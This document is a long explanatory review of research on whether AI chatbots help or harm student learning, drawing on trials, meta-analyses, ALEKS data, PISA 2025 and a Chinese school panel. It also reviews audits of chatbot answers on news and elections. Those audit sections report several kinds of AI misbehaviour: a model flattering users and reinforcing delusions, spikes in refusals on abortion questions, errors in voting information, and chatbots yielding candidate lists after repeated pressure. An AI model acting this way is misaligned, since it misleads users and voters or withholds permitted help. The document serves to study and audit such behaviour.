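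Limiting access to a chatbot can also reduce its benefit. In a trial with 334 university students in Berlin, students who could question an AI tutor throughout a session on two economics texts scored 0.34 SD higher than students with the textbook alone. Those who had to read for ten minutes before the tutor became available scored 0.13 SD higher than the textbook group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

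*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* found that people give up sooner after using AI. According to Contractor and Reyes, participants in the same study who asked for hints scored 0.29 SD higher on later unaided problems than those who asked for answers. The participants chose what to ask for, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one at Middlebury. The finding about persistence could matter more than any single score, because a student who gives up sooner will also learn less from the next topic, and a test on the first topic would not show that.

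Two studies of programming found learning losses after AI-assisted work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had developers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Contractor and Reyes report that the developers who used AI scored substantially worse on a later test without it. Among the AI users, those who asked the assistant to explain the code it had generated did better than those who delegated the work or debugged by repeatedly asking the assistant.

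Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, compared 55 computing students who wrote three short C programs with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the programs and the search group 69%. When the students then answered questions about the tasks without seeing their code, the order reversed:

| | ChatGPT group | Web search group |
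|---|---|---|
| Score on the programs | 89% | 69% |
| Recall straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall 48 hours later | 39% | 52% |

Both groups forgot very little between the two quizzes, so the ChatGPT group's disadvantage arose while the students were doing the work, not from faster forgetting afterwards. The Middlebury gain fell from 7.2 to 3.9 percentage points over a week, although a drop of that size could easily be chance. In both trials, the group that was ahead on the first test was still ahead on the second.

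The quiz asked partly about general programming and partly about details of the code the students had submitted. People remember less about code they didn't write, and the ChatGPT group considered only 45% of its code its own. Low recall of those details doesn't prove that the students would write worse programs the following week. A new programming task without ChatGPT would have tested that directly.

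### What the averages combine

Contractor and Reyes compared their result with 14 earlier trials that tested students unassisted and had a control group without AI. On average, AI raised scores by 0.19 SD, with a margin of error from 0.08 to 0.29. The results ranged from the loss with the plain chatbot in Turkey to a gain of 0.86 SD among engineering students who followed a structured series of prompts. Students in that trial who used the same assistant without the prompts gained only 0.09 SD.

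Results for mathematics look better still. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis of maths studies that is updated every two months. In the November 2026 version, the average gain across 37 studies with 6,061 participants is 0.52 SD. Such averages can be too high if researchers and journals publish successes more readily than failures. Adjusting for this lowers the estimate only slightly, to 0.50, but widens the margin of error, which then runs from 0.00 to 0.72.

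That average is weak evidence about students who use an ordinary chatbot alone. In most of the studies, someone had modified the AI or its output to make it better at teaching, and in nine, teachers or researchers used AI to prepare or support the lessons. The gain also varied with the teacher's role. It was 0.68 SD when AI supplemented a teacher's lessons, 0.21 when neither group had a teacher, and 0.09 when only the control group had one. In the last two cases, the true effect could be zero.

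The maths studies also vary in quality. Only 12 of the 37 assigned individual students at random, and the average effect in those 12 was 0.35 SD. Studies could be included even if students had AI during the test, and whether they had it made a large difference in programming. Only three studies tested students after a delay.

Some of the difference between maths and programming may therefore come from how researchers ran the studies. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026), a meta-analysis of studies of college and university students, found no significant differences between disciplines, or between older and newer versions of ChatGPT. If newer versions don't teach better, it may be because the lessons seldom required abilities the older ones lacked.

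The same chatbot can seem to help students a lot or not at all, depending on what the control group does. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024), Pardos and Bhandari gave 274 people maths problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no help. Participants with ChatGPT's hints improved by 17%, and those with no help by 1.85%, but the gains from ChatGPT's hints and human hints did not differ significantly. The relevant comparison depends on whether the student would otherwise have had a tutor.

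How much students learn also depends on how long they study. The Middlebury trial held study time fixed, but students at home can stop when the work is done. Suppose a chatbot helps a student learn 20% more per hour, but the student studies for 30% less time. The student then learns 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 times as much as before, a loss of 16%. With the same hourly gain, the student would learn less overall if study time fell by more than a sixth.

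According to Contractor and Reyes, a study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues (2026) found that AI users lost marks in exams, but the loss was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as students without AI scored the same as those students. This suggests that AI users lost marks because they spent less time on homework, but the study doesn't prove it, since fast finishers may differ from other students in other ways. Saved time also can't explain the harm in Turkey, where all the classes practised in sessions of the same length.

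Pooled results in this field warrant some caution. One of the field's most cited meta-analyses, by Wang and Fan (2025), reported large benefits from ChatGPT. Six days later, other researchers published a reanalysis that found substantial publication bias in the same data, but the reanalysis received much less attention. The journal retracted the meta-analysis almost a year later, in April 2026, because of discrepancies in the analysis. Strohmaier and colleagues also cite a 2026 audit of 14 meta-analyses on AI in education, which found serious faults in every one. They removed a study from their own November version after learning that it had reused another group's data without acknowledgement.

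### Trials that last for weeks

Most of the evidence of harm comes from single sessions. If harm built up as students kept using AI, longer trials should show worse results, but so far they do not. The table lists the trials in Contractor and Reyes's comparison that lasted one to eight weeks, and an after-school English course in Nigeria.

| Students | AI group | Control group | Effect on unassisted test |
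|---|---|---|---|
| 1,423 pupils in Sierra Leone | Gemini's guided learning mode in half of weekly maths lessons for eight weeks | Usual lessons | +0.26 SD |
| 759 secondary pupils in Nigeria | English practice with a chatbot and a teacher | No AI | +0.21 SD on the school's regular exam |
| 349 physics pupils in China | AI hints or feedback over five weeks | No AI help | +0.03 to +0.21 SD, none significant |
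| 77 medical interns in China | Two weeks of teaching with ChatGPT | Bedside teaching with the same cases | −0.07 SD, not significant |
| 187 dental students in China | One week of training videos plus ChatGPT | The same videos | +0.67 SD on a practical test |
| 110 medical students in China | One week of revision with ChatGPT | Revision with other internet resources | +0.40 SD |

Gains also increased with time in the maths meta-analysis. The average gain was 0.39 SD after one hour with AI and rose by 0.14 SD with each doubling of the time, which would make it about 0.8 SD after eight hours. The extra hours may not have caused the extra gain, since longer studies may have had better-planned lessons or more teacher involvement. But if ordinary classroom use steadily eroded what students know, we would expect the gains to shrink with time.

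These trials tested AI that was built into a course. Teachers were in the room in Sierra Leone and Nigeria, and the Sierra Leonean trial used AI designed for learning. Students who paste their homework into a chatbot on their own get none of that support. The longer trials are good evidence that schools can use AI without harming learning, but weak evidence about what happens when nobody organises its use.

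Most of these trials also stop when the course does. Contractor and Reyes compared 14 trials and list only the one on Python and Codex as having a delayed test, which was given a week later. A pupil who does well in an end-of-term exam may remember little of the material two years later, with or without AI.

### Wrong answers and changed habits

None of these tests was designed to find out whether students absorb subtle errors. An exam score shows how many answers are right. A student who never learned a method and a student who confidently learned a false method both lose marks, but only the second has a false belief to pass on. To tell them apart, researchers need to look at which wrong answers students give.

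Researchers could give two groups of students the same AI explanation, but add one plausible mistake, such as a wrong date, to one group's version. A week later, everyone would answer a question that offers the wrong date as an option. If 20% of the students who had seen the mistake chose it and 5% of the others did, the mistake would have given about 15 in every 100 readers a false belief. A third group could read the same mistake in a textbook, to show whether people are more likely to believe it when it comes from a chatbot. The researchers would have to correct the mistake afterwards, and could test the students again to see whether the correction worked.

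Trials would also need to include errors of different kinds. Students in the Turkish school saw so many wrong answers that some may have stopped trusting the chatbot. Someone who gets 98 right answers in a row has less reason to doubt the 99th. A trial in which half the answers were wrong is therefore weak evidence about careless speech from a chatbot that is nearly always right.

Changes in habits are even harder to detect. More than 80% of Middlebury students already used AI when the trial took place. Participants studied for up to 35 minutes, with or without a chatbot. If a year of chatbot use had already made them less patient readers, it would have affected both groups equally, so comparing their scores would not have revealed it.

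A trial long enough to detect such a change would have to keep its control group away from chatbots for years, including at home. A more practical design would randomly assign schools to different rules, such as requiring more classwork without AI, and test the pupils every year. This would measure the effect of the rules rather than of chatbots themselves, and it would miss the effects of any habits shared by pupils in all the schools. Those effects might appear in the scores of whole populations, such as those from the international PISA 2025 tests of 15-year-olds, but researchers would have no randomly assigned control group to compare them with.

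## Is the change visible in whole populations of students?

Trials show how a chatbot affects a few hundred students over a few weeks. To find out whether ordinary use has already changed what millions of students do and know, researchers have to use records that schools and software companies collected for other purposes. Nobody assigned these students to use AI or avoid it, so researchers need another basis for comparison.

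### Problems that a student can paste

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) examines ALEKS, an online maths platform that more than four million students use each year. A chatbot can easily do some ALEKS problems but not others. A student can paste a word problem about mixing two solutions into a chatbot and copy the answer back within seconds. A graph problem can't be pasted in the same way, because the student has to read a plot and move points or lines on the screen. If students use chatbots to do their homework, the time they spend on word problems should have fallen relative to graph problems after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

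The researchers had 3.2 million records of students working on problems between summer 2015 and summer 2025, in courses from Grade 5 (ages 10 to 11) to College Algebra. One researcher sorted 100 problems by hand. A language model sorted 86 of them the same way, and it then sorted the remaining problems in the records.

Suppose that word problems used to take 5 minutes and now take 3.6, while graph problems went from 4 minutes to 3.6. Word problems take 72% of their old time and graph problems 90%. Something has sped up both kinds, so the fall specific to word problems is 1 − 0.72/0.90, or 20%. The study does the same calculation for hundreds of topics at once with a regression:

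Y = δ + τ + β × (A × T) + u

Y is the average logarithm of the time students spent on one topic in one quarter of a year. δ is the topic's usual level, so a hard topic doesn't distort the result. τ captures whatever made students faster or slower on every topic in that quarter, such as a new version of the software. A is 1 for word problems and 0 for graph problems. T is 0 before ChatGPT and then rises by one each quarter, and u is what the other terms leave unexplained. β is therefore the extra change in Y per quarter for word problems, compared with graph problems, after ChatGPT.

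For college students, β is −0.0284. Because the times are in logarithms, each quarter multiplies the time on word problems by e^(−0.0284), or 0.972, a fall of 2.8%. After eleven quarters, the combined factor is 0.73.

| Students | Time on word problems relative to graph problems, after eleven quarters | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| College | −26.9% | −34% to −19% |
| High school | −31.3% | −37% to −25% |
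| Middle school | −9.0% | −15% to −3% |
| Grade 5 | −1.3% | −9% to +7% |

The time students spent on the graph problems themselves hardly changed. The pattern by age makes sense if chatbots are the cause, because older students do more of their work alone.

These percentages come from the end of a fitted straight line, so they are larger than the average fall over the period. A simple before-and-after comparison gives 10% for college and 14% for high school. Older students were already getting slightly slower at word problems relative to graph problems before ChatGPT. If that trend would otherwise have continued, the true falls are nearer 36% and 37%, but it looks partly cyclical and might have reversed anyway. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but its direction is fairly clear. When the researchers randomly shuffled the labels "word" and "graph" 1,000 times, changes as large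 as the real ones in high school and college almost never appeared.

### The same kinds of problem under supervision

Students might have become quicker at word problems for a reason unrelated to AI. Rismanchian and colleagues checked this with a falsification test, which looks at a setting where the proposed cause is absent. More than 400 American colleges use an ALEKS placement test to decide which maths course a new student can take. Some students sit the test under supervision at a testing centre and others sit it at home. If chatbots explain the change, students should have become faster only at home, rather than in both places.

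Across 12.2 million response times, unsupervised students became 11.6% faster on word problems relative to graph problems over the eleven quarters. The estimated change for supervised students was within a hundredth of a percentage point of zero, with a margin of about three points either way.

A general gain in speed is therefore an unlikely explanation. But the check covers only time spent on a test, and the larger falls occurred in study sessions that nobody supervised. Applying the result to homework assumes that students who use chatbots in a placement test at home also use them to practise, which is reasonable.

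### What students still knew

Spending less time on homework does no harm if students learn as much, so the researchers also looked at whether students answered correctly under supervision. The placement test adapts to each student, so stronger students see different questions from weaker ones. But one question in every 30 comes up regardless of how the student is doing. Students gave 6,698 supervised answers to 66 of these questions between mid-2020 and the end of 2025.

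The regression is the same as before, except that the outcome is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a student who gets 60% right has odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by 2.6% per quarter relative to graph problems, or 25% over eleven quarters (p = 0.037).

A 25% fall in the odds of a correct answer means a smaller percentage fall in the number of correct answers. A student who would have answered 60 questions in 100 correctly now answers about 53 correctly, because the odds drop from 1.5 to 1.125. The margin of error for the odds ratio runs from 0.56 to 0.98, so the true figure could be as low as 46 or just under 60.

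The evidence for this loss is much weaker than the evidence on study time. The data include only about 300 answers per quarter, or four to five per item. A simple before-and-after comparison gives an 18% fall in odds, with a margin of error that just includes no change. When the researchers shuffled the labels across all items, 5.6% of the shuffles produced a change at least as large as the real one, compared with 2.7% when they shuffled only among items of similar difficulty. The baseline is also a problem, because these data begin in mid-2020 and the years before ChatGPT were mostly pandemic years.

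The result was the opposite on tests taken at home. In 3,223 unsupervised answers, the odds of getting a word problem right rose by 85% relative to graph problems (p = 0.021), which would raise a student's chance of a correct answer from 60% to about 74%. A college that looked only at home tests would have concluded that its new students were getting much better at word problems.

Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use predicts both a fall in supervised scores and a rise in unsupervised ones. The rise is good evidence that students use AI during tests at home, but weaker evidence about why supervised scores fell. The same pattern would appear if students had become worse readers for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Supervised scores on word problems would drop, because these problems usually take more reading than graph problems, while chatbot use at home would still raise unsupervised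 scores.

Some evidence points against this. Weaker readers would probably take longer over word problems or give up on them sooner, but supervised students spent as long on them as before. American reading scores have also fallen less than most in PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, trending down 7 points over a decade compared with an average of 27. However, Chalkbeat's *PISA results 2025 show US gaining as other countries decline* (2026) notes that the OECD attached a warning to the American results because incomplete responses from schools meant it could not rule out bias.

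The researchers never observed anyone using AI. The study times and the test answers come from different groups of students, so nobody can check whether the students who rushed their practice were the ones who later got questions wrong. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth has interned there. The company gains if colleges believe that students need to practise without AI, but it has less to gain from evidence that its home tests overstate what students know. ALEKS added no AI tutoring of its own during the period, so a change in the product is unlikely to explain the results.

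The comparison could also understate the harm. If students who outsource word problems become worse at graph problems too, the shared loss will show up in τ rather than β. And the method won't work for much longer, because AI models can now read images and operate a web browser. Once students use them for graph problems as well, the gap between the two kinds of problem will shrink, and students will appear to have gone back to doing their own work.

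### PISA 2025

PISA covers far more of the world than ALEKS, and students take it in supervised sessions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published the 2025 results in September 2026. It tested a sample of students in each of 91 countries and economies, 760,000 in total, to represent about 33 million 15-year-olds (OECD, *International launch of PISA 2025*, 2026).

| Subject | Change, 2015 to 2025 | Change, 2022 to 2025 |
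|---|---|---|
| Reading | −28 points | −14 points |
| Mathematics | −22 points | −9 points |
| Science | −7 points | No significant change |

These are averages across OECD countries, and in 2025 they were the lowest so far in all three subjects. About 20 points correspond to a year of schooling at that age, according to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, although the pace of learning varies a lot between countries.

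The students also answered questions about AI. According to the OECD, 46% of students across its member countries said they use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. Only 14% said they never or almost never used one for any of the schoolwork covered by PISA's questions.

The OECD's *Student school life and beyond* reports that the link between AI use and science scores depends on what students use AI for. Students who don't use it to summarise texts, draft assignments or do research score about 20 points higher than those who do. For the vaguer purpose "to help me learn", weekly users do about as well as non-users, while daily and occasional users do worse. In the same report, students said they did about 1.4 hours of homework a day, 11% less than in 2022, which fits the ALEKS findings.

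At least part of the 20-point gap, which is equivalent to a year of learning, must come from differences between the students themselves. For summarising and research, students who use AI twice a year or less score below both those who never use it and those who use it between once a month and twice a week. Two chatbot sessions a year can't set a student back a year. If chatbots caused the gap, we would expect scores to fall steadily as use rose, with the lightest users close to the non-users.

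Students who struggle with a text likely have more reason to ask for a summary of it, in which case low scores would lead to AI use instead of the reverse. Family background would tend to raise frequent users' scores, since they tend to come from better-off homes and non-users from poorer ones. The OECD adjusted for background when comparing students by frequency of use, but it had no earlier test scores for the same students. It warns against treating the link between AI use and scores as cause and effect.

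### Declines that began before chatbots

The fall in average scores over time is no easier to attribute to chatbots. Average reading scores peaked around 2012. They fell 28 points over the decade, but about half of that drop had happened by the 2022 round, before ChatGPT. Mathematics scores fell 22 points, more than half of them by the same round.

How much of the fall since 2022 is due to chatbots depends on how reading scores would have changed without them, which PISA can't show. If scores would have dropped by another 14 points anyway, as the earlier trend might suggest, chatbots did no net damage. If schools would have regained 6 points after the pandemic, something new lowered scores by 20 points.

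The pandemic complicates any such projection. In *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning*, Luskova, Buliskeria and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 291 estimates from 42 studies and estimated an average learning loss of about 0.12 SD, or 30% of a school year. On PISA's scale, that is between 6 points (converting the share of a year) and 12 points (converting the SD). The fall in mathematics scores since 2022 is within that range.

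But the students who took PISA in 2022 had been through the pandemic too, so a lasting loss of the same size in both groups would not lower scores further. The 2025 group was younger when schools closed, at 10 or 11, and the closures may have harmed them differently. Still, closures alone explain little, since Sweden kept its schools open in spring 2020 and its reading score fell by 21 points between 2022 and 2025, while Costa Rica closed its schools for about 20 weeks and had no significant change. Schleicher, the OECD's director for education, concedes in *The State of Global Education, according to PISA* that the data don't explain the decline. He points to habits such as reading less for pleasure and missing more school.

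Some of the fall may reflect lower effort rather than lost knowledge. PISA doesn't count towards a student's grades, and students reported making less effort in 2025 than in 2022 or 2018. More of them gave fast, wrong answers, and scores fell most in the later parts of the reading test. Chatbots could have contributed to the drop in effort, since people in trials gave up sooner after using AI. But the OECD measures the rise in hasty answers from 2018, so that rise may have begun before chatbots arrived.

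Comparing groups of students gives mixed evidence on whether AI is lowering scores. Between 2022 and 2025, reading scores fell by 20 points among advantaged students and by only 4 among disadvantaged ones. We would expect this pattern if AI caused the decline, because advantaged students use it more often. But in mathematics the lowest scorers lost more than the highest scorers, and the average science score held steady even though students use chatbots for science homework too.

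### Following the same students

PISA is a repeated cross-section, meaning each round tests a new group of 15-year-olds. It can therefore track changes in the average but not in any one student. A panel tests the same students repeatedly. Researchers can then use each student's earlier scores as a baseline and see whether a decline begins before or after the student starts using AI.

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, built a panel of this kind from school records in a county in central China. It covers 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 for up to 30 months. The records include monthly closed-book exams, high-school and university entrance exams, and the time between opening and submitting each homework assignment. In June 2025, the students reported when they had first used generative AI. About 80% had used it by then.

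The researchers measured how much each user's scores had changed since the month before adoption, and compared that with the change over the same period among students who never adopted AI. Before adoption, the two groups had nearly identical scores and trends. Six months or more after adoption, the users' homework scores were 18% higher and they finished an assignment in about 45 minutes instead of 64, but their monthly exam scores were 20% lower.

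Performance on entrance exams, which cover several years of material, declined more slowly. The average loss among all users was about 7%, but among those who had started at least two years earlier it was 18% on the university exam and 24% on the high-school exam. If that is right, a trial lasting a few weeks would miss most of the damage.

Losses were also larger among students who used AI more. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years* reports a loss of about 5% among students who used AI for up to an hour a week and 30% among those who used it for five hours or more. Newer users seem to have lost less. The estimated loss after five months of use fell from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% by June 2025, perhaps because students or teachers had adapted.

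These losses are very large. Monthly exam scores fell by 1.4 SD, whereas the plain chatbot in the Turkish trial lowered scores by 0.19 SD. Part of the difference arises because Strömberg and colleagues average each student's marks over seven to nine subjects. Averages vary less than marks in one subject, so the same fall in marks equals more SDs. Measured against the spread within a subject, the loss is about 0.7 SD, still more than three times the Turkish figure.

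PISA, where one SD is roughly 100 points, gives a rough check on whether losses of that size could be common. If the 46% of students who use chatbots weekly had each lost 0.7 SD, the OECD average would have fallen by about 32 points in every subject. Since 2022 it has fallen by 14 points in reading and 9 in mathematics, and has not changed in science. The average 7% loss on the Chinese entrance exams is a better comparison, because PISA also tests skills that students build up over years. That loss corresponds to a little over 0.2 SD within a subject and would lower the OECD average by about 10 points. The reading and mathematics results are consistent with a fall of that size, but the science result is not, unless something else raised science scores.

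So the full Chinese losses are unlikely to apply to weekly users everywhere. The students in that county may have outsourced more of their homework, or the estimate may be too high. The estimate's main weakness is that students chose when to start using AI. A student who loses interest in school might start using a chatbot and stop studying in the same month, and the resulting fall would be wrongly attributed to the chatbot. Strömberg and colleagues answer that only five students who weren't using AI ever had a fall as large as the average user's. Sudden slumps are therefore unlikely to explain most of the loss. Students also reported their starting dates from memory, although teachers had told them to look up when they registered their accounts.

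### What national tests could add

National and international tests, unlike ALEKS and the Chinese panel, use samples that represent whole countries, and PISA's results go back to 2000. Three additions would make these tests far more useful for detecting damage from chatbot use.

Usage logs would replace students' own accounts of how much they use AI. Rismanchian and colleagues cite an earlier study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those whose work clearly showed AI use denied it. Such denials can hide most of an effect. Suppose that 80 students in 100 use AI, that using it lowers each user's score by 9 points, and that half of the users deny it. Of the 60 students who say they don't use AI, 40 actually do, so the group's average score falls by 6 points. The survey would then show a gap of 3 points between admitted users and everyone else, when the true effect is 9. With the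 students' consent, logs could also show whether they asked for explanations or for finished answers, and how often the AI's answers were wrong.

Supervised anchor questions, which stay the same from one round to the next, would show which skills had changed. They should include pairs like those in ALEKS, with one task that students often hand to a chatbot and one that they rarely can, such as summarising a long article and carrying out a measurement in a laboratory. If chatbots are eroding skills, scores on the first kind of task should fall faster. Designers would need to match the two tasks in each pair for reading difficulty, so that a general decline in reading did not produce the same result.

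Finally, the testers could return to some of the same students two or three years later. This would separate students who were already weak when they took up AI from those who became weaker afterwards. Retesting the same students also reduces the number needed. Researchers need about 6,300 students in each of two equal groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 PISA points, but about 3,100 in each are enough if an earlier test accounts for half of the variation in scores. Real studies would need more, because students at the same school resemble one another and some drop out.

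The Chinese panel comes close to this design, with repeated supervised exams and timed homework, though it relies on a single survey for AI use. The OECD will publish more results from PISA 2025 in April and May 2027, including a full analysis of how well students learn with digital tools. These results come from the same round of testing, so they can't show how those students fare later. New trend figures arrive only every three or four years, according to the OECD's *What is PISA*. Chatbots and the way students use them can change completely in that time. Because few non-users are left, a follow-up that begins in 2029 may have to compare heavy users with light ones.

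## What are people told, and do their beliefs and judgement change over time?

Most adults no longer take exams, so school records can't show whether chatbots are changing what adults know. Researchers would have to find out what answers people got from chatbots and then test whether those people's beliefs or judgement changed. They can look up what a newspaper printed in March 2024, but they can see how ChatGPT answered a question that month only if someone asked it then and kept the reply.

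### Keeping a record of the answers

Metaxa and Engler argue in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026) that researchers should ask chatbots the same questions every day or week and archive the replies. Answers vary at random, and they also change when a developer alters the model or its standing instructions, or when the web pages it searches change. Companies also add filters that affect what users see, and many chatbots now remember earlier conversations and adapt to the user. A single audit therefore describes how one version of a product treated one kind of user in one week.

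*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes Metaxa and Engler's AI Watchman, a working monitor that draws its questions from more than 3,000 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics and records which questions each model refuses. They report that GPT-5 refused more questions about abortion in September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion pills. The refusal rate returned to normal a week later. A yearly audit would almost certainly have missed this increase, though the monitor can't show what caused it.

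Software can recognise refusals more easily than errors. Monitoring accuracy also requires people to keep the answer key up to date, because a voter registration rule that was correct in June may be wrong by October.

Such a monitor should keep some questions fixed so that changes over time are visible, and add fresh ones because companies can fix the answers they know about. After NPR showed Microsoft which questions Bing's search summaries had failed in the propaganda test, Bing stopped producing summaries for those questions. The language of the question matters too. NPR cites a study in *Nature* in which models described China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. The monitor should also use several kinds of account, some new and some with a long history. MIT researchers are studying how election answers vary between users, but they told Hsu that it was too early for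 firm conclusions (*Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*).

Metaxa and Engler's early work suggests asking each question 15 to 25 times to get a reliable result, which soon becomes expensive. A monitor that put 500 questions to eight chatbots in two languages, 20 times each, would collect 160,000 answers a week. Even then, if a chatbot got one question wrong 30% of the time, a batch of 20 answers could easily show an error rate anywhere from 10% to 50%. Repeats are therefore most useful for spotting a large change in the answers to a particular question. To track only the average error rate, it would be better to ask many more questions once each.

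### The product and the developer interface

Most auditors save labour by having a program send questions directly to a model through a developer interface (API). The answers may differ from those in the app, which adds its own instructions, filters and memory. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton-led audit, measured the difference for ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5. The team used 14 opening messages on subjects such as vaccine conspiracies and delusions of grandeur. Another model played the user for 20 turns, and research assistants pasted its messages into the ChatGPT website. The team ran the same conversations through the API, using the versions that OpenAI offers for testing how the chat product behaves.

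ChatGPT-4o flattered users, reinforced delusions and otherwise behaved badly nearly twice as much through the API as on the website. It referred users to outside help 40 times as often on the website. With ChatGPT-5, the gap was smaller and in the opposite direction, so auditors can't apply a standard correction to API results.

Results through the API also changed over time. In August 2025, an earlier project found about ten times as much bad behaviour as good in ChatGPT-5. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test in October, under the same model name, good behaviour outweighed bad by a similar factor. Their audit is small and doesn't measure factual accuracy, which might differ less between the API and the app. A monitor could check this by using the API for most questions and putting a random few to the app every week.

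### Audits of news and voting answers

Metaxa and Engler cite an early 2025 test in which the BBC gave four chatbots access to its own journalism and found factual errors in 19% of the answers. In a larger test that followed, run by the EBU and BBC, journalists from public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them and a major accuracy problem in 20%. Journalists know their own stories well, so they are good judges of the answers. But their employers have a stake in the result, because the EBU and BBC report argues that publishers should have more control over how AI companies use their work.

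Few audits repeat the same test, but NewsGuard's do. They found that leading chatbots repeated false claims in the news 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). A rate like this can rise without answers becoming less accurate if chatbots decline fewer questions. For example, if a chatbot declines 30 of 100 questions and gets 18 wrong, about 26% of its answers are wrong. If it later answers all 100 and gets 26 wrong, the headline rate rises from 18% to 26%, although its answers are as accurate as before. Monitors have to report refusals separately to show whether this has happened.

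Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test by the company Forum AI, in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error. In a July 2026 experiment by NPR and NewsGuard, chatbots debunked false narratives roughly three-quarters of the time. The two tests used different questions and standards, so the better result in July isn't evidence that chatbots improved between May and July.

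Voting rules are a good subject for an audit because they have official answers and a mistake can keep someone from voting. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026), by the founder of the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, gives the results of the group's audit of chatbots. In October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% had a mistake that could have led a voter to miss a deadline, skip a required step or turn up on the wrong day. An NPR story on the audit, published the day before the American midterms, cites a survey in which about half of adults said they used chatbots, and about 42% of those users searched for information with them (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*).

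The nonprofit took its questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so they resemble what people type. The average across chatbots is still not the error rate a typical voter meets, because it ignores how many people use each one. On voting questions, Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. If nine in ten voters asked ChatGPT and the rest asked Claude, about 12% of their answers would be wrong or outdated, compared with 22% in a simple average of the two.

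Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the auditors had used an API for part of the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar. NPR's own test showed why a monitor should include follow-up questions. All five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates, but four supplied lists after two or three prompts, including a message that the user was in a hurry.

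De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, found a similar error rate in June. They asked six models about elections in ten states, with web search switched on, and compared the answers with official sources. In English, 12% of the answers to ordinary voters' questions were outdated or inaccurate, including two that gave the wrong date for Election Day. Another 16% were correct but left out something that could get a voter turned away or a ballot rejected. The failure rate was therefore 12%, or nearly 30% if omissions count, as they do under Wachter and colleagues' definition of careless speech.

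Only 55% of answers in Spanish were both correct and complete, compared with 71% in English, and 18% of the Spanish answers were outdated or inaccurate. The researchers asked each question once. They chose states where rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so the national error rate may be lower.

The same models did much better when questions contained well-known false claims, such as those about voting machines, and none endorsed such a claim more than 4% of the time. This supports the earlier suspicion that chatbots can avoid endorsing propaganda and still get routine local details wrong.

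| Audit | Date | What counts as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC | 2025 | Major accuracy problem in a news answer | 20% |
| NewsGuard, from The Next Web | August 2025 | Repeats a false news claim | 35% |
| Forum AI, from Bloomberg Government | May 2026 | Any factual error in an election answer | Nearly 36% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | Outdated or inaccurate voting answer, in English | 12% |
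| NPR and NewsGuard | July 2026 | Doesn't fully debunk a propaganda claim | About 25% |
| Gardner | October 2026 | Wrong or outdated answer on voting logistics | 13.9% |

The failure rates cannot show a trend because each row measures something different. None of these audits followed the people who receive such answers. Testers at the AI Democracy Projects (2024) warned of a "steady erosion of the truth" through hundreds of small mistakes, and thought confused voters might give up. To check whether they do, someone would have to find voters who had received wrong answers and see whether they voted.

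### A month of judging the news

Some researchers have followed users for a few weeks. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot can teach people to recognise fake news. In each of three sessions over four weeks, participants judged whether four news headlines, each with a picture, were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, and judged them again. Then they judged new headlines and pictures without help.

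The chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points on the items it discussed. People who started with the wrong answer changed their minds in 81% of conversations. But when participants judged new items alone just after the discussion, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week four than in the first session. They judged real news no less accurately than before, and the whole decline came from accepting fake items as real.

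Rani and colleagues conclude that AI help may weaken people's ability to detect misinformation. Their study gives only weak support for this, because it had no control group judging news for a month without a chatbot. Boredom or harder items later in the study could also explain the result. The unassisted items also came at the end of a roughly 40-minute session, when participants may have been tired.

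The scores from the start of each session are a cleaner measure of skill, since participants had not used the study's chatbot for two weeks. Those scores fell by 6.8 points over the month, with a margin of error from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7, so there may have been no loss. The larger fall is also imprecise, as the reported statistics imply a margin from about 7 to 24 points. The difference between the two falls could be chance, so the study doesn't establish that people do worse straight after using AI than at the start of a session.

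The analysis covers only 67 of the 105 people who started, because 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded ten who failed attention checks. The chatbot was also unusually reliable because the team had removed in advance the items it misjudged, so the results can't show what happens when a trusted chatbot is occasionally wrong.

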